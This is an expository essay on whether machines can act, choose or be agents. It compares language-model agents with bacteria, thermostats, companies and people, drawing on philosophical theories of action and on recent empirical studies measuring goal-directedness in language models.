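# Whether machines can choose or act as agents: artificial systems compared with organisms and social agents

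## What it means to act, to choose and to be an agent

An agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. An action is something a system does, as opposed to something that merely happens in it or to it. People act, animals seem to, and we commonly say that companies and governments do too. Technology companies now sell AI systems as "agents", but the name does not settle whether those systems act.

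Philosophers usually introduce action with the example of raising an arm. Suppose a patient raises her arm to call a nurse. An hour later, while she is asleep, the nurse lifts the same arm to fit a cuff. The arm goes up both times, but the patient acts only the first time. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that the arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. He is commonly read as asking what extra ingredient turns a movement into an action, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes this reading as contested. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had looked for that ingredient in desires or acts of will. Some recent philosophers doubt that an action can be divided into a movement and something else. Defenders of the most widely accepted modern theory think it can, and they find the extra ingredient in the person's reasons.

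### The standard theory

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense of a request for a reason for acting. If someone answers "Why did you sneeze?" with "pepper", they have given a cause rather than a reason, but the answer to "Why did you open the window?" is normally a reason. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social, and it does identify intentional action by a question one person can ask another.

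Anscombe's best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is sending water to a house. Asked why he is doing that, he says the water is poisoned and he wants the people in the house dead. Each answer gives a wider description of the same event. If he says he was not aware of doing what one of these descriptions states, then he was not acting intentionally under that description, though he may have been under others.

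Donald Davidson adopted the idea that an action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. For Davidson this is one action, intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the prowler. On his account, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description.

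According to Davidson, two mental states make an action intentional. In a 1963 paper, which opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he called the first a "pro attitude", a deliberately loose term that covers desires, values, a sense of duty and even a sudden urge. The second is a belief that the action is of the kind the person favours. Together they form the "primary reason" for the action. This reason rationalises the action by showing what counted in favour of it from the person's own point of view, and Davidson held that it also causes the action.

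The causal claim was the controversial one, because many philosophers of the time thought that reasons make an action intelligible without causing it. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, something has to make that true, and Davidson's answer is that this desire caused the trip and the other did not. Philosophers who reject the causal account need another answer. Some say it is enough that Larry would have gone even if he had not cared about the soda.

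Causation alone turned out not to be enough for intentional action. Davidson himself imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not let go on purpose. Some revised theories require that the desire or intention keep guiding the movement while it takes place. Others require sensitivity to circumstances, so that a climber who was really letting go would have moved his fingers differently on a stickier rope. Neither approach has won general agreement.

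Later versions of the theory also put an intention between the reason and the movement, since a person who wants clean teeth does not go to the dentist until they intend to go. Choosing belongs at this step, because on one common account, to decide is to form an intention and so settle what to do. A person may deliberate first, comparing the reasons for and against each option, but need not. For example, a driver on a familiar road changes gear without comparing options.

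All this describes adult human beings fairly well, but it is less clear what else it describes. Davidson thought that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that animals lack the concept. Since he defined action in terms of intentional action, he seems committed to saying that a cat stalking a bird does not act. Few philosophers now accept that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund". If neither animals nor infants act, it is hard to explain how reasoned action arose in evolution or how it develops in a child. A test strict enough to exclude the cat's stalking might also exclude much of what adults do from habit.

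The theory's defenders can reply that it describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds, as the same encyclopedia explains in its entry *Agency*. This modest reply gives up little worth keeping. But it means that Davidson's test alone cannot settle whether a machine acts, because the machine might have agency of some other kind.

### A ladder of agency

Four kinds matter for comparing machines with organisms and organised groups. They run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

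- Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour that needs no thought or reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues claimed it for bacteria in 2009, on the ground that a bacterium is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal.
- Acting for reasons is doing something because of what one takes to be the case and what one wants or values. The standard theory is a theory of this.
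- Reflective agency is the capacity to assess one's own motives and to endorse or reject them. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that it separates persons from other agents. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she did not want it has a desire about a desire.
- Moral agency is the capacity to answer for what one does, so that others can reasonably expect an explanation or an apology.

Other versions of the ladder have slightly different levels. One Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text starts lower, with involuntary behaviour, followed by the purposeful activity of a spider, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. The philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels, minimal, intentional and rational, at a May 2026 symposium held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Sebo recommended asking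 which capacities bear on the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

A system can have one level of agency without having the next. A dog fetches its lead because it wants a walk, but nobody supposes that it reflects on that desire first. A four-year-old acts for reasons long before she is old enough to be held criminally responsible.

A system may not have to be a minimal agent before it can act for reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues make metabolism a requirement for minimal agency, so on their view no existing machine qualifies. Yet a philosopher who adopts Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, has no obvious reason to deny that the same machine acts for reasons. Taken together, the two views imply that a machine could act for reasons without being a minimal agent. This sounds absurd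 because it combines two theories that disagree about what it is to have a goal. Much of the dispute about machines depends on that disagreement.

Agency is also distinct from intelligence and consciousness. Barandiaran told the symposium that current AI may be intelligence without agency, and Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher of mind and language, questioned the assumption that greater intelligence would bring agency. A bacterium would be the opposite case, with agency but very little intelligence.

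People also disagree about whether agency requires consciousness, meaning subjective experience. If it does, even a machine that behaved exactly like a person might not be an agent. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, argued that the forms of agency relevant to governing AI do not require consciousness. She noted that researchers can at least look for goal-directedness or long-term planning in what a system does, whereas consciousness has no widely accepted computational equivalent. It therefore seems unwise to make every claim about agency depend on first settling whether a system is conscious.

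### How a language-model agent is built

Most of the AI products that companies now call agents are language-model agents. They run a large language model in a loop with memory, tools and a task, so that the model's outputs change its later inputs. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code wrapped around the model.

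On its own, the model only continues a text, the prompt, one word or word-fragment at a time. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give the example of ChatGPT continuing the prompt "Elephants don't play" with "chess". Initial training on a vast body of text makes the continuations statistically likely. Further training makes them more useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which rewards make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The model itself keeps no record from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply any memory the system has, as well as any connection to things outside the text.

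Suppose a user asks such a system for a seat from Paris to Lyon on Friday, arriving before noon, for at most 60 euros.

1. The harness joins the request to some standing instructions and to a written list of tools, here a timetable search and a ticket purchase. All of this together is the prompt.
2. The model continues the text. The continuation has a format that the harness recognises as a call to the timetable search, with the cities and the date filled in.
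3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text: a train at 7:58 for 74 euros, one at 8:58 for 52, and one at 10:58 for 39 that arrives after noon.
4. The model runs again on the longer text. This time the continuation picks out the 8:58 as the only train that meets both conditions, and calls the purchase tool.
5. The purchase fails, because someone else has just taken the last seat. The harness adds the error message, and the next continuation is a question to the user: would 74 euros be acceptable?

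The loop pauses there until the user answers. The model produced only text, and conventional software ran the search and attempted the purchase. The aim came from the user. Still, no programmer wrote a rule for this particular failure, and the system changed its behaviour in a sensible way when it happened.

If asked why it tried to book the 8:58, the system will probably give a good answer, that no other train arrived before noon for under 60 euros. Anscombe's question therefore seems to apply. Davidson's distinction raises a problem, though, because the explanation is one more continuation of the text, and a reason that fits the purchase need not be what produced it, just as the cream soda fitted Larry's trip without explaining it.

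### Two uses of one word

In computing, "agent" describes how a system is designed. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy (how they select actions). This excludes a simple thermostat, which responds to the temperature but never changes its rule for responding. But the definition doesn't explain what counts as an action, and it doesn't require that anything matter to the system.

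According to Facal, philosophers typically reserve the word "agent" for members of moral and political communities. Problems arise when public discussion shifts from one use of the word to another. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a political philosopher, told the symposium that agency in the philosophical sense involves interacting with an environment, adapting to it and directing oneself. He said AI agents do the first two but don't direct themselves, because people assign their goals. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, found that systems trained that way meet her own three criteria in rudimentary form: a boundary between agent and environment, influence over the environment, and behaviour aimed at outcomes that matter to the agent. But because designers fix the boundary and specify the goals, she preferred to speak of degrees of agency-like capacities.

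This disagreement is more than a misunderstanding between two disciplines. Dominic Martin, a professor of ethics, required only some representation of the world, some motivational state such as a goal, and the ability to act on both, and he concluded that the threshold for agency may be lower than people assume. Hattiangadi held that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are not agents in any meaningful sense. The two disagree about what has to be going on inside a system before words like "goal" are literally true of it, so agreeing on vocabulary would not bring them closer.

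### Five cases and four proposed differences

Any account of agency has to deal with five cases. A bacterium is alive and appears to seek food without thinking. A thermostat keeps a room at a temperature someone else chose, and hardly anyone calls it an agent. A language-model agent uses the language of reasons fluently while working on an assigned task. A company has no brain, but it signs contracts and pursues strategies, and philosophers call such an organised collective a group agent when they credit it with its own beliefs, goals and actions. The fifth case is a person, which every theory has to get right. Some of the symposium's participants doubted that human agency should be the benchmark for everything else, and Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people meet, given how much biology and upbringing shape human goals.

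Those who think machines fall short as agents tend to point to one or more of four differences. The first is self-maintenance. Organisms keep rebuilding themselves, and their goals may originate in that process. The second is embodiment, which means having a body through which to deal with one's surroundings. The third is reflection, the ability to examine and change one's own motives. The fourth is social participation, which includes both growing up among other agents and being answerable to them. None of the four seems to separate machines from everything else. A bacterium maintains itself but does not reflect, and a company is answerable to courts but has no body apart from those of its members.

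## How to tell whether a system pursues goals

A bacterium swimming towards sugar, a thermostat switching on a heater and a language-model agent looking for a train ticket all seem to pursue goals. That impression is weak evidence, because people attribute goals freely, as when we say that water seeks its own level or that a jar lid refuses to budge. A useful test has to separate such figures of speech from cases in which a goal explains what the system does.

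### The intentional stance and the thermostat

Daniel Dennett gave one of the most permissive answers. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's material and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on its purpose, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works inside. The intentional stance treats the thing as rational. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program by tracing its circuits, but a player who assumes it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen can often guess the next move. For Dennett, a system we can predict richly and reliably in this way really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing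 more to having them.

One problem with the intentional stance is that it also fits a thermostat. We can say that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, "believes" that the room is at 17, and so switches on the heater. Dennett accepted this. He thought thermostats differ from people in how much they believe and want, and that no sharp line separates the two.

Even a broken device or a rock can be described as having a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a broken thermostat whose output never changes perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a mathematical version of the same problem. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. Behaviour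 alone therefore never establishes what a system's goal is, or whether it has one.

The usual solution is to attribute goals to a system only when doing so is useful. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) says that a system has goals in a minimal sense when attributing them helps us predict, understand or control it. He denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. A chess program is different, since saying "it wants to capture the queen" helps an opponent predict its moves. This test excludes the rock but leaves the thermostat as a borderline case, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts the same behaviour as "it switches the heater on below 20 degrees", which does not mention wanting.

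### Criteria that depend on the level of description

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders tried to define agents without mentioning beliefs or desires. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) they proposed three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it in effect learns from experience.

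They added that a system meets or fails these criteria only at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to attend to. One of their examples is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches many games sees the play improve and will call the machine adaptable, but someone who can read the program sees a fixed procedure that updates some stored numbers after every game. The procedure itself never changes, so at this level the machine isn't adaptable.

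A neuroscientist with complete knowledge of a child's brain could describe fixed laws operating on changing connections between cells, but nobody would conclude that the child does not learn. So the programmer's greater knowledge of a system is not by itself a reason to prefer the programmer's view. Floridi and Sanders would say that the right level of description depends on its purpose. This is sensible, but it means that two people with different purposes can disagree about whether a system is an agent without either being wrong.

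### Whether agency is relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, turned this observation into a general claim. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a decision that the system does not determine. Together, the four decisions make up a "reference frame".

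The boundary between a system and its surroundings is the clearest case of something that depends on our choice. When a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. With a learning program, we can draw the line around the whole neural network or around its last few layers, and the choice changes which policy counts as best. Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causes we include in our model. Whether it has a goal depends on what we accept as meaningful goal pursuit, as in the example of the rock. Whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive depends on whether we count any change of output as adaptation or require the rule itself to change.

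Agency can be relative to a frame and still be real, as speed is. A train passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once we have settled what counts as adapting, whether a given thermostat adapts is an empirical question, and we can get the answer wrong.

The comparison with physics makes the claim look a little stronger than it is, though. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues present their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames for later work. So far they have made a good case that "is it an agent?", like "how fast is it going?", is an incomplete question without a frame.

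They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They themselves suggest that we might rank frames by how useful they are for prediction or explanation, which is Dennett's standard again. A frame in which the rock is trying to convince observers does badly by that standard, while almost any frame that is useful for predicting people describes them as pursuing goals. If so, frame-dependence doesn't change how we classify the clear cases. It matters mostly for borderline cases, which include thermostats and language models.

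### Changing what the system's actions do

Another approach is to intervene on the system instead of redescribing it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not adjust if the pipe were widened. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

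Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes where the cheese is placed, so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has had enough trials to find out. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It should also start going left if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

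The formal procedure generalises this. Alongside the ordinary variables (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese), the model has a "mechanism" variable for each rule that connects them. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and checks which ones respond. In the example, only the mouse's decision rule responds, so the procedure identifies the mouse's choice as the decision. To separate ends from means, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects. The mouse stops responding to the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, but it still responds to changes in how it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions. The strongest is that agents respond optimally to every change they know about, which real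 mice and firms do not always do.

A thermostat by itself is not an agent by this test, because it does not adapt. If an installer wired the heater in reverse, so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was too cold and leave it on as the room got colder. But if the engineers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its design process therefore passes the test, because the engineers would do the adapting.

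A trained policy with frozen weights gives a similar result. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and once they are frozen, nothing the system encounters can change them. Suppose a policy has learned to steer a car in a video game, and someone then swaps the effects of left and right. The frozen policy will keep steering into the wall, but retraining it in the altered game would produce a policy that steers correctly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process counts as an agent and that the learned policy by itself generally does not.

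If the same policy is still learning, nobody has to intervene. The crashes reduce its rewards, its learning procedure adjusts its weights in response, and after enough crashes it steers the other way. The adaptation now happens inside the running system. During the first few minutes, however, an observer could not tell the learning policy from the frozen one.

A bacterium probably belongs with the thermostat here. If sugary water began to carry a poison that the bacterium could not detect, it would keep swimming towards the sugar and die. Over many generations, selection would favour bacteria that behaved differently, so the lineage would adapt rather than the individual. This classification conflicts with the view that bacteria are the clearest case of minimal agency. However, Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created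 them, and they recommend including that process when looking for goals.

Language-model agents are harder to place. Their weights are usually frozen too, but new text can change what they do. Suppose a railway swaps two of its booking tools, so that "hold" now buys a ticket and "buy" only reserves one. If the written list of tools mentions the change, a competent language-model agent would probably call "hold" to buy a ticket, with the same weights as before. It would then pass the test as a person does, by adapting once informed. If nobody updated the list, the agent would have to notice from the results that something was wrong, and how well it did that would vary from model to model.

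The causal test is also frame-dependent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" selects moves using a "critic's" estimates of how much reward each move will bring. Their procedure finds two agents in this system, because the actor and critic respond to different changes. A coarser diagram of the system, which omits some of the inner variables, contains one agent, and they regard both diagrams as accurate. When a human and a robot share a single goal, the procedure treats them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake.

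### Learning from consequences

Fred Dretske judged whether a system pursues goals by how it came to behave as it does. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the criterion with a bird whose visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the pecking is an action because the bird learned to peck when in that state, and learned this partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

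The criterion excludes the thermostat. A thermostat also has an internal state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer set up that connection. The criterion also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter so much when evolution or design can set up the same connection. The objection has some force, but one could reply that a system that merely carries out what its designers knew has little independence from them.

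Butlin instead objects that Dretske's criterion counts too much as action. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it guessed a label for each picture, then adjusted its weights using the correct label. It developed internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to output "panda", and it has these patterns because of that correlation. Labelling a panda is therefore an action by Dretske's criterion, but AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing any goal.

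AlexNet is an example of supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. In reinforcement learning the feedback is only a reward, and what the system does affects what it encounters next. A system called DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, had to discover which moves led to points later on. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and after each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

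R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a game gives ten points for opening a door and none for picking up the key that opens it. All the estimates start at zero, and γ is 0.9. The first time the system opens the door, the formula gives 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for opening the door rises, say to 10. The next time the system picks up the key, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Picking up the key now has a high estimate although it earns no points, and the system will tend to pick it up because doing so leads to opening the door.

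Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks this. On his "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if it learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to how those outputs contribute to later success. Reinforcement learning normally meets this condition and supervised learning does not. One exception is a system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin does not count it as an agent, because pulling one lever does not change what it faces next.

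Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen systems. He thinks a policy that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. On this view, history can matter even when behaviour is identical. He says that if engineers used supervised learning to train a second system to copy every move DQN makes, the copy would not be an agent. He also accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Readers who find that absurd have a reason to prefer the causal test, under which how a system came about matters only if the adapting happens during that process.

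Developers train language models by both methods. The first stage, predicting the next word of existing texts, is very close to supervised learning, because the text supplies the right answer and the model's guess has no effect on what it receives next. Butlin concludes that models with only this training are not agents. He also mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further with rewards based on people's judgements of its replies. Whether this training meets his criterion depends on what counts as an output. If each word does, the training seems to qualify, since every word becomes part of the input for the next and the reward depends on the whole reply. If the whole reply counts as a single output, the model resembles the player of slot machines.

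The case for goal pursuit is clearer when a developer rewards a model for finishing long tasks with tools. A search early in the task changes what the model has to work with later. By Butlin's criterion, such a model has learned to take some steps for the sake of later ones. But much of what it writes still comes from its training to predict text, and it may be impossible to tell whether a particular step, such as asking the user a question before buying a ticket, came from that training or from the rewards.

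### Profiles instead of a verdict

Dung draws on several of these theories and treats them as describing different dimensions of agency. He uses five.

- Goal-directedness, at the minimal level, is the useful-to-attribute kind described above. At the high level, the system represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and selects accordingly. Psychologists test for this in rats by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive. A rat that presses out of habit carries on for a while, whereas one guided by the outcome presses less.
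- Autonomy begins with starting to behave without someone else's prompting. A high level also requires relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help. It is low if a person supervises and corrects the system, and high if the system achieves its goals in the physical world unaided.
- Planning requires at least a learned sensitivity to what leads to what, as in Butlin's account, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
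- Acting for reasons, which he calls intentionality, requires beliefs. Dung suggests that it may also require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or reject them.

The table applies these definitions to the five recurring cases. The entries for the thermostat and the company are the most open to dispute.

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Acting for reasons |
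|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Minimal | Minimal | At least minimal | None | None |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Minimal, once installed | High, for one room's temperature | None | None |
| Language-model agent | Minimal, perhaps more | Low: it usually needs a task from a user | Low to high, depending on tools and supervision | Minimal or more, if it learned from rewards over several steps | Unsettled |
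| Company | High | High | High, if its employees count as part of it | High | Disputed |
| Person | High | High | High, except in cases such as locked-in syndrome | High | High |

The thermostat does surprisingly well on efficacy because it changes the temperature of a room without help, while a chatbot without tools can only produce text for someone else to act on. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness has no agency at all, however well it does in the other columns, so whether the thermostat counts as even a very limited agent depends on its borderline entry for goal-directedness.

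He says one system has more agency than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on some. By this standard, neither the bacterium nor the language-model agent has more agency, because the bacterium starts moving by itself and the language-model agent may plan. This doesn't give a yes-or-no answer, but a single score would require deciding how much planning makes up for how much dependence on a user, and any particular weighting seems hard to justify.

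Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also describe systems by profiles, but for developers and policymakers. Their "agentic profiles" are based on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and cover systems from narrow, single-task assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose ones. The profiles don't include whether a system acts for reasons. This makes sense for their purpose, since a regulator can learn a good deal about how much supervision a system needs from what it can do unaided, whether or not it has reasons of its own.

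### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Measurement faces an immediate difficulty: a system that fails to reach a goal may have been pursuing it incompetently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

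A result of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using imprecise height measurements. Models measured repeatedly when estimating a block's height was the whole task. When it was one step in a larger task, all of them took significantly fewer measurements, and most then chose their blocks badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Some of the models may also have had a competing goal from their training, such as keeping answers short.

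Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mazes written as text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to full of walls. For each combination of size and wall density, the model made ten attempts at each of ten random grids.

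The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids and got 66.6% of moves right in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that the model had merely learned a habit such as heading for the bottom right corner.

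The most informative results come from mazes with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. This comparison is a rough version of the causal test, since the key is needed to reach the goal in only one of the two mazes. The model's behaviour changed a great deal, but not as much as it should have. The researchers suspect that the model learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress. In another set of mazes with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

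To learn how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified around 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal. However, with only four possible moves, some of the agreement must be coincidence, and the researchers could not reliably change the model's behaviour by altering the activity used by the probes.

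Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with that last step. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of small programming tasks and identified 122 components whose activity indicates what the model will do next. Using this activity from three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began a task, they could correctly describe the task more than 90% of the time, though another language model marked the descriptions and gave credit for partial matches. When they copied the activity into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same task there, in different code. A thermostat has no internal state that comes before its behaviour and can produce it by different means, so this is better evidence of a goal than successful prediction from the intentional stance.

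The state also lasts while the model writes the code for the task, although it fades towards the end. The model's design gives it no way to carry a state forward over many words, so Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps recreating the state by working out its current aim from the instructions and the code it has written so far. Halfway through a task, they changed what the 122 components took in from the instructions, and the model switched to a different task. They also found that models of this size did not reliably keep to an aim when something unexpected got in the way, whereas a thermostat keeps the heater on if someone opens a window.

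## Whether selecting an option is choosing it

The train-booking agent selected the 8:58 from three trains, and the selection served a goal. Someone could accept both points and still deny that the agent chose the train. A tossed coin also selects one of two options, but nobody thinks it chooses. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since at least the 1970s about what makes a selection a choice and whether computers can choose.

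### Deciding, choosing and being allowed to decide

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's summary, he held that deciding is a computational activity that someone could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgment, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first converting them into a common unit.

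Suppose a woman has a job offer abroad and a father who is ill at home. A program could give the job seven points and staying with her father nine, then select the option with the higher score. In Weizenbaum's terms, the program would have decided, whereas the woman can choose to stay without scoring either option. This distinction captures how such choices seem to the person making them, but it is weaker as an argument that computers cannot choose. People are unaware of much of what their brains do, and the woman's brain may have weighed her options in a way a computer could copy.

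In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, it also includes first investigating and evaluating the options. A coin can at most "decide" in the narrow sense. Moor thought a computer could decide in the broad sense, and his example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

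Samuel estimated that exploring every possible line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, so his program could not search to the end of the game. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a formula whose terms each stood for a feature of the board. It adjusted the weights of the terms and tried out new ones by playing many games, some against itself. It began as a poor player and went on to beat a champion. Moor found it natural to describe this as decision making, because the program identified the available moves, evaluated them and selected one on that basis.

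Moor considered several reasons for denying that the program decides. One is that it uses a formula, but a person could use the same formula, only more slowly. Another is that deciding has to be conscious. Moor replied that drivers in heavy traffic make complex decisions while thinking about something else. A third is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor thought this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. Voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them.

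Weizenbaum could have accepted most of this. In a passage Moor quotes, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but objects that "they ought not be given such tasks". He argued that even when a computer's decisions were correct, it would have reached them on a basis no human being should accept. Moor answered with MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. It could show a doctor which rules had led to a recommendation, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its advice acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor concluded that we should find out how competent a computer is at a given kind of decision and what would follow from letting it decide. He would have barred computers only from deciding what our basic goals and values should be.

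In human affairs too, whether something can choose is a separate question from whether it should be given the decision. A judge may not hear her own brother's case, even though she is able to choose. Football referees use a coin, which cannot choose, to settle which team kicks off. Weizenbaum also separated the two questions. In a 1998 interview, which Pörksen (2023) published in English as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he saw little point in debating what is technically feasible and refused to measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do. His argument for leaving some decisions to people would therefore still hold if machines were proven able to choose.

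### How a language model selects a word

Samuel's program compared moves, but a language model compares tokens. For every token in its vocabulary the model calculates a score, z. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and T is the temperature, which a developer or user sets. Suppose there are two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the first candidate has probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. At T = 0.5 its probability rises to 0.88, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.62. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the leading candidate more likely, while raising it brings the probabilities closer together.

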